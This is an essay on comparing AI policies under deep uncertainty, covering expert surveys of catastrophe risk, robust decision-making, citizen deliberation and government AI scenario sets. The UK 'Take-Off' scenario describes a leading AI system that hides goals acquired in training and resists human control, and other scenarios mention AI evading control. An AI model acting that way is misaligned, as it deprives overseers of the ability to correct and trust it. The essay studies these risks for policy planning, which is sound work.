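# Comparing AI policies across many possible futures when citizens and experts disagree about the odds

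## Why AI policy stalls over the probability of catastrophe

Decision-making under deep uncertainty is a branch of policy analysis for cases where the people involved cannot agree how likely each possible future is. Its methods include robust decision-making, exploratory modelling and assumption-based planning. With all of them, analysts first identify the conditions under which each proposed policy would fail, and consider the odds only later. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, developed these methods from the 1980s onward, at first for military planning. Planners have since applied them to water supply, flood defence and climate policy.

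Some people who build advanced AI systems think the technology could kill everyone, while others in the field think that is close to impossible. Governments could respond with safeguards ranging from incident reporting (a duty on companies to tell a regulator when a system causes harm) to licensing to a halt on training more powerful models. A halt would be very expensive. It may still seem worthwhile to someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten, but wasteful to someone who puts it at one in ten thousand. So an argument about a safeguard easily turns into an argument about the probability of catastrophe.

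In *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), from Washington State's public-affairs broadcaster TVW, Aaron Scher said that the median AI researcher sees "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects catastrophe if developers build superintelligent AI with present methods. Sceptics argue that such warnings distract from more immediate harms and could lead to rules that favour the largest companies.

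### How far apart the estimates are

Scher was citing AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian business-press report on the survey, about one in ten of the invited researchers replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. All had published in 2023 in one of six leading conferences or journals. They estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The median in the previous round, conducted in 2023 and published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), was 5%.

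Scher's paraphrase was narrower than the question, which also covers futures where people survive but permanently lose control. The question also has no deadline. The sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in those venues.

Estimates of the probability of catastrophe vary with the question asked. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts about a catastrophe that AI directly causes and that kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. For 2030, the figures were 0.08% and 1%. In March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction from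 any cause by 2100 at about 5%. AI accounted for roughly 3 of those 5 percentage points, according to the updated text of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts took part in a Delphi study, a survey in which respondents can revise their answers after seeing the group's. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes between late 2025 and late 2030. But "catastrophic" was the highest level on a five-level scale that covers many kinds of harm, and an outcome can qualify while falling far short of extinction.

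Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the self-selected audience at a Harvard University event gave a median answer between 40% and 60% to a version of the AI Impacts question. Professionals also disagree widely. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises the replies. Three mathematics professors said 60–80%, others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to give a figure. The individual estimates listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy) to under 0.01% (Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta).

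Part of this spread comes from comparing answers to different questions, but most of it remains when the question is the same. Portfolio's report pools responses to three similarly worded versions of the AI Impacts question and finds that 26% of respondents put the probability at 25% or above, while nearly half put it below 10%.

### Why more evidence has not closed the gap

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND of advanced AI forecasting, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) concluded that differing definitions explain some of the disagreement. But people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and researchers directed and checked the work.

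One cause is that nobody can score these forecasts. A weather forecaster can learn over a few hundred days whether a stated 10% means 10%, but AI catastrophe offers no such record. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", and in the same interview that "Nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, is harsher, saying that a scientific claim has to be one that people can prove or disprove (Scripps News, *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*).

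New evidence also tends to be incomplete and to bear on an early step in the long series of events that could lead to catastrophe. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published the findings of four researchers who had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The researchers concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models were helping. Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one sceptic said the report "is missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is among the most worried, agreed that the debate needs far more and better evidence.

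Full disclosure would have helped, but probably less than either of them hoped. Outsiders would have learned how fast research is going, but they would still have had to judge whether faster research leads to systems that escape control, and whether such systems could kill people on a vast scale. An adversarial collaboration in which AI sceptics and people concerned about AI risk worked through each other's arguments also left the two camps far apart.

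*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than human experts give. The models presumably learned from much the same text, including reports of earlier surveys, so their agreement adds little independent evidence about the odds.

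### What makes uncertainty deep

Planners had already faced similar disputes over climate and floods. *Agreeing on Robust Decisions* (Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues, 2014), a World Bank working paper, uses a definition of deep uncertainty that RAND researchers published in 2003. Deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the models that relate the forces shaping the future, the probabilities of the key variables in those models, or the value of the outcomes.

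People disagree about AI catastrophe in all three ways. They disagree about how the world works. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps News that he finds it easy to imagine a much smarter AI tricking a person into building and releasing a lethal virus. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, compares the task to assembling Lego without instructions and thinks it would more likely fail. The surveys show that people also disagree about probabilities. Finally, people who accept the same forecast can want different things because their values differ. When AI Impacts asked which global pace of development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Some of that split must come from disagreement about facts, but it would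 be surprising if all of it did.

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight separated ordinary risk from uncertainty, reserving "risk" for ignorance that people can reliably quantify. Insurers can price car crashes because they have records of millions of them. Knight's distinction depends on whether anyone can measure the odds, while the later definition adds that the parties disagree, including about what is worth having.

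### Settling the odds first, or the options

Most policy analysis follows an approach that Kalra and colleagues call "agree on assumptions". The parties first agree on how the future will probably look, as a single forecast or a set of probabilities, and analysts then rank the options against it. Kalra and colleagues use a proposal to protect New Orleans against category 5 hurricanes, the strongest class, to show how this goes wrong.

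Engineers estimate that the project would cost about $20 billion. Suppose that such a storm has a 1 in 500 chance of striking in any year and would do about $25 billion of harm. Discounted to present value at the two annual rates that US rules require, the benefits come to $1.3 billion (at 7%) or $6 billion (at 3%), so the project looks like a poor one. Now suppose that climate change and sinking land make the floods five times as likely over the century, which is within the range of current estimates. At the 3% rate, the benefits rise to $23 billion and the project pays. Counting the damage more fully raises them to $46 billion. Side effects, such as the people and businesses that a safer city attracts, could halve or double any of these figures, so analysts could put the benefits anywhere from $0.6 billion to $92 billion without making an arithmetical mistake.

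Kalra and colleagues expect two problems when a policy choice rests on an agreed forecast. Because the assumptions decide the result, each party presses for those that favour the option it already wanted, and the process stalls. If the parties do agree, the winning option may be brittle, meaning the best choice under the agreed forecast but a bad one if the forecast is wrong. Extreme outcomes make matters worse. They cite the economist Martin Weitzman, who showed that if very large climate damages are not improbable enough, cost-benefit analysis leads to the conclusion that all greenhouse gas emissions should stop at once. Human extinction is about as extreme as an outcome can be, which may be why so much of the argument over AI depends on a few percentage points of probability.

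The alternative, "agree on decisions", starts from the options. Analysts test each option under many sets of assumptions, including each party's, and look for the conditions in which it fails to meet its goals. After this analysis, the parties try to agree on what to do.

The paper illustrates this with a stylised local government choosing among three plans for a forested river catchment. Four experts disagree about future rainfall and demand for timber, so the analysts treat each expert's view as one possible future and score every plan in all four, from −4 to +4. Plan 1 does best if the future resembles the past. In the wet future that one expert expects, it scores −2 while Plan 2 scores 3, a shortfall (its "regret" in that future) of 5 points. Plans 2 and 3 are never more than 1 point behind the best plan. A cautious government can therefore drop Plan 1 without deciding who is right about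 the rain, and choose between the other two on cost or feasibility. The expert who expects the past to continue would still prefer Plan 1, but would lose at most 1 point under either of the others.

The parties also do not need to agree on how to combine different kinds of goods into one total. Analysts can report lives saved and money spent separately, so nobody has to accept a price for a life before the analysis can start.

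Kalra and colleagues think it sensible to pick the option that does best on the most likely forecast when prediction is reliable or a bad year is tolerable. Several of them helped develop the methods they recommend, and the example of an invented forest illustrates the procedure but does not show that real opponents come to agree.

Robert Lempert, a RAND researcher and co-author of the paper, has also argued that when a policy rests on a forecast, its opponents can cast doubt on the forecast instead of arguing against the policy. The forecast may well be the weaker of the two. If a case for licensing AI developers opens with a 10% chance of catastrophe, opponents can reply by questioning the survey's response rate and the wording of its questions. They may be correct, but their reply doesn't show whether licensing would be worth having if the chance were 1%.

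This distrust of forecasts has a history at RAND. In the early 1980s, analysts there were building computer simulations of combat to advise on weapons and strategy. When Argentina landed troops on the Falkland Islands in April 1982 and a British task force set sail, everyone knew which forces would meet, and there were weeks to make a prediction before they did. Colleagues who doubted the simulations challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their models were meant to give insight.

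In 1993, Steven Bankes distinguished two kinds of model. The first combines known facts into a substitute for the real world and can be used for prediction once validated. The second, exploratory models, are used to work out what follows from each of many sets of assumptions, without favouring any. Around the same time, James Dewar and others at RAND devised assumption-based planning to help the US Army revise its plans after the Cold War. In 2003, Lempert, Steven Popper and Bankes set out robust decision-making, which combined exploratory modelling and assumption-based planning with scenario planning and decision analysis.

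### The same dispute in front of citizens

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot to reflect the population. Members hear evidence, deliberate with facilitators, usually over several days, and make recommendations to a government or parliament. The format suits questions where experts agree on the main facts and the public has to weigh the values. On AI catastrophe, the experts would disagree. If the Nordic researchers gave evidence, one would put the probability at 70%, another would say the risk is low, and a third would say that no estimate is possible. Members could not check these claims in a few weekends and might trust whoever spoke best. Lay people also do not simply adopt the experts' view. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the probability of an AI event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median expert said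 62% and the general public 35%.

An assembly could instead start from the options. Members could test one safeguard at a time against a set of futures, such as those in the UK government's AI scenarios. The set would include both the future the alarmed witness fears and the one the sceptic expects. For each safeguard, members would ask where it fails and what its downsides are if it proves unnecessary.

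Comparing policies across many futures may help citizens get past the dispute over the odds, but this needs to be tested. It may work for incident reporting, which could be useful in nearly every future and would impose only a modest burden. A halt on training is harder, because a sceptic would have to concede much more than one point on a nine-point scale. If a halt helps only in futures that half the citizens consider fantasy, they will have to decide whether those futures are likely enough to justify it (whether their chance exceeds the break-even probability). They may then return to the same dispute that the witnesses left unresolved.

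## How participants set the goals, the options and the uncertainties

Before citizens can test a licensing law or a halt on training against many futures, somebody has to write down which options to test and what would count as success. Robust decision-making begins with this step, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes organised as four lists in a framework called XLRM. X stands for exogenous uncertainties, which decision-makers cannot control; L for levers, the policy options; R for the relationships that link actions to outcomes; and M for the measures of success.

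Suppose a national government wants to know how to oversee the training and release of the most capable AI models. A group's first attempt at the lists might look like the invented example below.

| List | Possible entries |
|---|---|
| Uncertainties (X) | How fast models improve; whether a very capable model would evade human control; whether testers can spot dangerous abilities before release; whether other countries adopt similar rules; whether small, cheap models catch up with the largest |
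| Policy options (L) | Keep the present law; require incident reporting; require independent tests before release; license training runs above a set amount of computing power; halt training above that amount |
| Relationships (R) | Licensing delays some models, which postpones both their harms and their benefits; strict rules push some developers abroad; tests prevent harm only if a regulator can act on the results |
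| Measures (M) | Deaths and serious injuries; whether people can still correct or switch off the systems; costs to developers and users; useful products delayed; how easily a later government could reverse the policy |

People who disagree about the odds can write these lists together. A sceptic can accept "a model evades human control" on the first list without agreeing that it is likely, because the entries there are only possibilities to test. Similarly, someone who fears extinction can accept delayed medicines as a harm worth counting.

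Whether something is an option or an uncertainty depends on who is deciding. One government cannot control whether other countries adopt similar rules, so their adoption is an uncertainty. For a group of states negotiating a treaty, it would be an option.

The relationships are the hardest list to fill in, because the parties may disagree about how the world works, as Larsen and Xing do over whether an AI could get a lethal virus released. Analysts can keep both accounts and test every option under each. *Participatory Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Führer, 2025), a doctoral dissertation at Delft University of Technology, describes researchers who look for good policies in one model and then test them in others built on different assumptions. This works only if the models are similar enough for the same policy to make sense in all of them.

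### The cycle of deliberation and analysis

The lists of goals, options and uncertainties are drafts. In deliberation with analysis, participants set the questions, analysts run the tests, and participants then revise their goals and options.

At the start, lay people can say which outcomes they could not accept and what they would give up to avoid them. They can also propose options, as lay participants in earlier exercises on AI policy have done. Analysts have to turn these statements into things they can measure, and say so when they can't. The participants hand over the four lists and, ideally, a threshold for each measure separating acceptable from unacceptable results.

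Setting a threshold for acceptable performance can simplify what experts have to judge. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018), which introduces these methods to philosophers, describes a stylised study of the reservoirs that serve metropolitan Boston. The researchers set the threshold at a 95% chance of fully meeting demand in any year, then identified the combinations of rainfall and temperature in which the existing reservoirs would miss it. This divided the climates under study into two groups, too dry and wet enough. Climate scientists then had only to judge how likely the dry group was, which is easier than forecasting the region's climate in detail.

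A threshold does not distinguish small failures from large ones. A system that meets demand in 90% of years fails the Boston test, and so does one that meets it in 30%. This could matter a great deal for AI. If a group's only threshold is that no AI event should kill more than 1,000 people, an event that kills 2,000 and the extinction of humanity count as the same failure. The group would need a second threshold, or a separate measure for irreversible outcomes.

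Next, analysts build the model and run it. If they explain each assumed link between cause and effect in ordinary language, lay people can check the assumptions even though they can't check the code. After the runs, analysts report the conditions in which each option fails and what it sacrifices. Participants then say whether those conditions worry them and whether the losses are tolerable.

Suppose the runs show that licensing fails when small models catch up with large ones, because a limit on computing power misses the small ones. Members could then add an option that licenses models by their tested abilities, and send the lists back for another round. Führer notes that if no option gives adequate results for the people involved, they should reframe the problem by adding options or changing the uncertainties or objectives.

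A review of the field found that researchers had focused mostly on analytical technique, much less on how people interpret the results together, and hardly at all on how those people reach a decision. Earlier studies mostly brought participants in at the beginning and the end, and only two described their activities in enough detail for others to repeat them.

### Workshops in The Hague and with students

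Führer and her colleagues tried out the early part of the cycle in The Hague, which aims to be climate-neutral by 2030. They held two three-hour workshops in May and June 2023 with nine municipal employees whom their contacts there had invited. The participants agreed on a goal for the city's transport system and wrote objectives with indicators. They then drew causal loop diagrams, in which arrows show which factors raise or lower others. In one group's diagram, for example, safe cycling routes increase bicycle use.

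The participants then proposed 25 interventions, none of which matched the projects the municipality was already considering. They voted for four to examine further, listed possible future events and trends, and asked how some of these would affect each intervention. One of the four was free public transport outside rush hours, and all day for people on lower incomes. The group expected that population growth would leave too little capacity and that a political shift to the right would end the funding.

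These tests exposed gaps in the earlier work. The participants had set no objectives for money or operations, but repeatedly raised funding and capacity when they imagined things going wrong. Their diagrams had also left out population and jobs, which drive the demand for travel, and had no loops that would limit growth. They later included population growth as one of the possible futures. The programme ended with the stress test, so they had no later session to add cost to their objectives.

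The participants said they understood the transport system better and had a shared view of the problem. They were civil servants working on transport and related fields, so the workshops are weak evidence of how well randomly selected people would do. The researchers considered turning the diagrams into a computer model, but this would have required more workshops, and the municipality saw limited benefit in it.

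A separate exercise used a computer model that simulates travellers choosing between cars, bicycles and other ways of getting around. Two groups of students, one from a business faculty and one from a technical university, played the government and a transport provider. They had no modelling experience, but they could use the results to choose policies, and they discussed matters that the model left out. However, they mostly looked at the chart of average results rather than the one that showed each scenario separately. An average hides the futures in which a policy fails, and the method is meant to find those futures. Analysts therefore need to take as much care in presenting results to participants as in collecting their input.

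### A language model as the first drafter

Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) tried to speed up the slow work of turning what people say into a program, using a set of prompts for a language model. Researchers first give the model a plain description of the problem and ask it to pick out the decisions, uncertainties, objectives and other parts. They then ask it to describe the problem from each party's viewpoint, keeping the parties' objectives separate instead of adding them into one score. In the last two steps, the model merges these descriptions and writes a program that simulates the merged version. The researchers check the output of every step and ask for corrections.

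The researchers tested the prompts with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant on two hypothetical problems. In one, a town's industry and farming pollute a lake, which suffers irreversible damage once pollution passes a certain level. In the other, a wind-power producer bids to sell electricity. They ran each problem four times with a full description, and the electricity problem another four times with a brief one. The first step needed fewer than one correction on average with a full description and between four and five with the brief one. The researchers supplied much of what the brief description left out. The programs also contained errors, including a miscalculation of the level at which the damage to the lake becomes irreversible.

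The researchers could catch these mistakes because they knew the right answer, and for the lake they had a standard program to compare with. A group framing a new question about AI would have no known answer to check against. No stakeholders took part in the tests, so they don't show whether lay people find it easier to contribute this way. Pei and colleagues also hope that a language model could point out viewpoints a group has overlooked, but in the tests they gave ChatGPT the names of the two parties to consider.

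Newer models would probably make fewer coding errors. A harder problem is that the model doing the drafting also makes choices. For the lake, ChatGPT proposed ways of measuring robustness that the description had not mentioned. ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, a more deliberate version, kept adding parts that nobody had asked for, which is one reason the researchers didn't use it. Participants in a real process would have to notice such additions and decide whether to keep them.

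### How framing alone can change the answer

The choice of measure can determine which policy ranks best, even if it seems like a technical detail. Helgeson describes a 2017 study by Julianne Quinn and co-authors of four connected reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin. The operators have to balance hydropower, water for farming and flood protection for Hanoi. A rule for releasing water involves 176 numbers, so there are too many possible rules to compare by hand.

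Quinn and her co-authors searched by computer for a shortlist of rules that no other rule beat on all three objectives. In one version, they simulated 1,000 sets of river flows and judged each rule by its tenth-worst result on each objective. They then showed that even subtly different ways of posing the problem, which they call "rival framings", could produce significantly different shortlists. They recommend exploring several framings because the managers never see the rules that a single framing removes.

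An invented example shows how this could happen with AI. Suppose analysts simulate 1,000 futures. Licensing costs 2 units in every future, and in 15 of them it prevents a disaster that would cost 100 units. Without licensing, the average loss is 1.5 units, so a group that judges by averages would reject licensing. A group that judges by the tenth-worst future would compare a loss of 100 with a loss of 2 and adopt licensing. If the disaster occurred in only five futures, the tenth-worst future would contain no disaster, and the second group would reject licensing too. A group that looked only at the worst future would still adopt it.

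Citizens could easily leave such a choice to the analysts without realising that it matters. The example also shows that the odds can return unnoticed, because once analysts take averages or count futures, the number of simulated futures that contain a disaster works much like a probability. The group therefore needs to know how the analysts chose the set of futures.

### Who writes the lists

One objection is that whoever writes the lists decides the result. A company could leave a halt off the options, or a campaigner could leave delayed medicines off the measures, and either could then present the result as neutral analysis.

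Helgeson identifies a subtler form of bias. Analysts often begin by dividing up the futures according to where one option fails, then use the same division to judge the other options, which may fail in different futures. If they began with licensing, for instance, they might never isolate the futures in which a halt does badly.

The usual reply is that the lists of goals, options and uncertainties stay open. Analysts can start again from a different option, and participants can add anything missing. Helgeson points out that this fits badly with decision theory, which expects people to settle on one description of a problem before they choose. For a group with deep disagreements, keeping several descriptions may be more honest. If the options rank differently under each description, the members still have to choose an option.

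The reply also depends on conditions that organisers may not meet. Participants need enough time for a second round, and analysts need a model that they can change between meetings. In the student exercise, the model ran so slowly that the researchers calculated every combination of policies beforehand. Students could choose among those policies but couldn't add new ones. Someone also has to notice what is missing. Führer observes that methods for comparing rival framings assume that the framings already exist and that nobody questions their legitimacy.

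If the lists stay open to changes, a determined group could keep reframing the problem until its favourite option came out ahead. An assembly could guard against this by recording every change with the reason for it and publishing the results under the earlier versions as well. It could also let witnesses from each camp add entries that nobody else may delete. Some risk would remain, but the problem is at least as serious when the parties try to agree on a forecast first, because somebody still writes the options and the parties also have to settle the odds.

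### Which tasks suit an assembly

Citizens are better placed to write some of these lists than others. In a blog post, *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) separates four tasks that people tend to group together as AI governance. Xiyue considers assemblies very well suited to one of them, saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept to pursue it. The post cites the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, whose members turned a long-term emissions target into policy proposals while weighing who should carry the burden. Of the four lists, this task mainly concerns the measures and the options.

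Xiyue would not ask an assembly to diagnose a technical incident, because investigators have to work quickly and need specialised knowledge, and sharing the details widely could be dangerous. It is harder to decide who should choose an emergency response, since officials have to act fast but need public authority. Xiyue would have an assembly set the limits of emergency action in advance. Members might decide, for example, that a regulator may order a company to shut down a model for a week but needs parliament's approval to go further. They could also name the signposts that would trigger those powers. Afterwards, an assembly could review whether officials had kept within the limits.

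Xiyue argues from general principles and one climate assembly, and does not report a trial on AI. The division of labour seems sensible, but the tasks overlap. Members cannot set a reasonable limit of one week unless experts tell them how fast an incident could spread, and on AI the experts may disagree. Reviewers would also need to know what officials knew at the time, which may include the sensitive details that Xiyue wants to keep from an assembly. Independent investigators could first publish an account that leaves out the dangerous parts, but the assembly would then have to trust their decision about what to omit.

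## How a set of plausible AI futures is built

To test a licensing law against a list of uncertainties, a group first has to combine them into complete futures, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten uncertainties with two possible outcomes each give 1,024 combinations. A computer can run a model through thousands of futures, but people discussing policy can keep only a few in mind. Those few will influence which safeguards look sensible, so it matters who picks them and how.

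### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

In 2023, British officials built a set of AI scenarios for 2030. They published it in April 2025 and replaced it in June 2026 with the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which comes with an account of how they built the original set.

They first chose five uncertainties that seemed both very important and very hard to predict: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how countries deal with one another over it. For each, they described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations.

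The officials then compared every outcome with every other, a technique called morphological analysis, and removed combinations that were implausible or inconsistent, which left thirteen. Experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, and the officials turned these into stories. More than 70 experts contributed to the project.

Because the consistency check works on pairs, one judgement can remove many futures. Suppose the officials had decided that very capable AI cannot go together with low use of it. The other three uncertainties could still go either way, so this decision would remove 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 futures, a quarter of the total. In 2026 the office still generally assumed that more capable AI leads to more use, but it acknowledged that AI could become more capable without being used more, for example if laws or slow-moving organisations hold adoption back.

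### The 2026 update

The office kept the five uncertainties with small changes and added a sixth, job losses, which the 2023 version had treated as part of how widely people use AI. Peer reviewers' comments led the office to separate the two, since a company can use AI heavily and still keep its staff. The office also scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty, as the table shows.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
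|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for access means that many developers compete and the best systems are affordable. A high score for security means that AI mostly does what its operators intend and that misuse is rarer and less severe.

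In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028. AI writes nearly all code, but people still have to step in occasionally, and many organisations are cautious about using it. Progress also slows in Open Frontier, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come close to the best private ones. Attackers gain more from this than defenders do, and operators sometimes lose control of their systems.

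In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks. The two futures differ in what people do with it. In Augmented Growth, humans keep overseeing most tasks, allies agree on safety standards, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market, British firms replace many staff, and unemployment rises to recession levels.

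Take-Off is the scenario closest to what people who fear catastrophe describe. From 2029, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The United States and China are in an arms race and neglect safety. The leading system acquired goals during training that lead it to resist human control, and it hides those goals while running critical systems.

### Why the scenarios have no odds and no British policy

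The Government Office for Science does not estimate how likely each scenario is. It reasons that scenarios are for situations where collecting more data or calculating probabilities cannot remove the uncertainty. It also expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios or to move from one into another, which would make it hard to assign each one a probability.

The scenarios also leave out any action by the UK government, so that officials can use them as a baseline. If Take-Off already included a British licensing law, officials could not use it to see what difference the law would make. The office adds that better futures are possible with the right intervention. Leaving out UK action completely is hard. In Augmented Growth, for example, the allies that agree on safety standards include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which the UK belongs. Britain therefore appears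 to have joined the agreement already, which makes the scenario a poor baseline for deciding whether it should.

Officials test a policy against all five scenarios. In each, they ask what would help or hinder it, who would gain or lose, and what they would have to start, stop or change now to keep it working. They then look for actions that are useful in more than one scenario.

For example, suppose officials are considering a licence for training large models in Britain. In Slow Burn, the licence would add to the costs of start-ups that have just been through a market crash, while existing security measures already contain most harms. In Open Frontier, it would not cover the foreign models that anyone in Britain can download.

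The office also recommends that officials choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. They can also imagine a shock, such as the failure of a policy that everyone expects to work. In one of the office's examples, the government and leading AI companies agree on a system of safety checks, but it fails because nobody can test a general-purpose system in every possible use.

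### Other ways to choose the futures

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, applied morphological analysis to more uncertainties. It started with 25 factors and narrowed them to nine by dropping those that mainly drive the others or follow from them. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have agreed to binding limits on AI development. The nine questions give 512 combinations of answers.

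Yes-or-no questions are easy to combine, but they lose a lot of detail. Another CFG question is whether AI agents can make the whole process of AI research at least three times as fast. The roughly twofold speed-up that METR's researchers reported at Anthropic would count as "no", the same as no speed-up.

CFG's team examined small groups of answers and ruled out some of the groups. For example, it dropped futures in which the US and China are in an AI arms race but AI cannot yet automate AI research, because it thought governments would probably not treat AI as a national security priority without the rapid progress that such automation brings. The team describes four such rules, which together would cut the 512 combinations to 210. It then grouped the remaining futures into about ten storylines and revised them with comments from 20 experts. Like the British officials, it considered the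 likelihoods and decided to leave them out.

CFG did not make job losses one of its nine questions because it regards them as largely a result of how autonomous AI becomes. In the British office's set, AI with the same abilities leads to stable employment in one scenario and mass layoffs in another. The British set is therefore more useful to a citizen who worries mainly about work.

A group can also start from the dangers it wants to examine. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota report on a workshop that a Canadian think tank held in Ottawa in March 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people, including security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives, spent a day on five scenarios. The organisers chose scenarios that would bring out neglected security risks, and built them from three variables: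 how fast AI improves, how reliably people can control it, and how many developers are at the forefront and how close they are to one another.

In three of the five Canadian scenarios, someone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities. Rival powers control it in one, a single power controls it in another, and nobody controls it in the third. In the mildest scenario, progress stalls and AI in 2030 is barely more capable than it is now. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think a stall is unlikely and include it to mark the edge of the range.

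Sarma and colleagues would choose AI futures the way defence planners choose contingencies. Planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is, because it is plausible, would have large consequences and would take a lot of preparation. Sarma and colleagues warn against planning only for comfortable futures that seem probable. They add that preparing for hard cases often produces tools that also help in easier ones.

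This is probably true of a government team that can evaluate AI systems, which would be useful in almost any future, but less true of a halt on training. A halt would sacrifice the most in the easier futures, where AI would have brought large benefits and little danger, and this way of choosing tends to neglect those futures. Sarma and colleagues say that another "AI winter", a period in which progress stalls, remains plausible, but they do not develop that scenario in detail.

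Language models could also stand in for the experts. A simulated panel would be cheap, and a group could consult it again whenever its list of uncertainties changed. But the panel might well leave out the extreme futures, such as a stall or an extinction, because language models' estimates of catastrophe cluster around 10%. Using models from several companies may not help much, since the models might share blind spots. Sarma and colleagues watched for this when they drafted their review with models from three companies.

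### Whether a set of futures can be neutral

A set of futures without likelihoods is less neutral than it looks, because somebody has to choose which futures to include. Leaving a future out has nearly the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, since it can't then count for or against any policy, though someone can still bring it up during the discussion.

CFG acknowledges one such decision, to leave out futures in which developers release powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse follows. It left them out "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy and the team wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. If a government used CFG's set to assess a ban on releasing such models, every release the ban prevented would be of a model that criminals or terrorists would otherwise misuse. The ban would look good in all of these futures, because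 the set omits those in which it only reduces competition and slows research.

The British set of futures doesn't fully cover the views at either end of the dispute over catastrophe. Even its lowest capability score means AI substantially more capable than today's, so it leaves out the future expected by people who think progress is about to stop. None of its scenarios fully depicts the extinction that others expect. In the Take-Off scenario, AI is hiding its goals by 2030, but the Government Office for Science mentions an existential threat only as the most extreme possibility for the following decade.

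The 2026 edition also no longer includes a future that combines the highest capability with systems that stay under control. The 2023 scenario that became Take-Off scored 4 for safety, but in 2026 the office merged it with a scenario about unpredictable AI and lowered the score to 1. Many people who build AI presumably hope for the missing future, and a strict safeguard might do more harm than good in it.

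Users can narrow a set further. When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios, it assumed that AI would be highly capable and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That choice is reasonable for studying how the health system would cope with advanced AI. But a plan to train fewer radiologists because AI would read most scans, for example, might do well in all three scenarios and fail in Slow Burn, where public opposition discourages some uses of AI in healthcare.

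The make-up of a set matters most when people count the futures in which a policy might help. AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything appears in one of the five British scenarios, while superintelligence appears in three of the five Canadian ones. Someone who counted the futures in which a halt on training might prevent a disaster would get very different impressions from the two sets. The sets differ because the Canadian organisers were looking for neglected threats to security, while the British organisers wanted a set that every government department could use.

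The same problem occurs when analysts use computer models. Quinn and co-authors found in 2020 that the way analysts sample futures changes which policies look vulnerable.

Someone also has to decide which futures count as plausible. CFG admits that people judge this differently, and it tried to limit the problem by debating its assumptions internally and then asking outside experts to challenge them. It excluded people with direct ties to industry, whereas the British office included some, such as Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Francesca Rossi of IBM. Neither organisation lists members of the public among its contributors.

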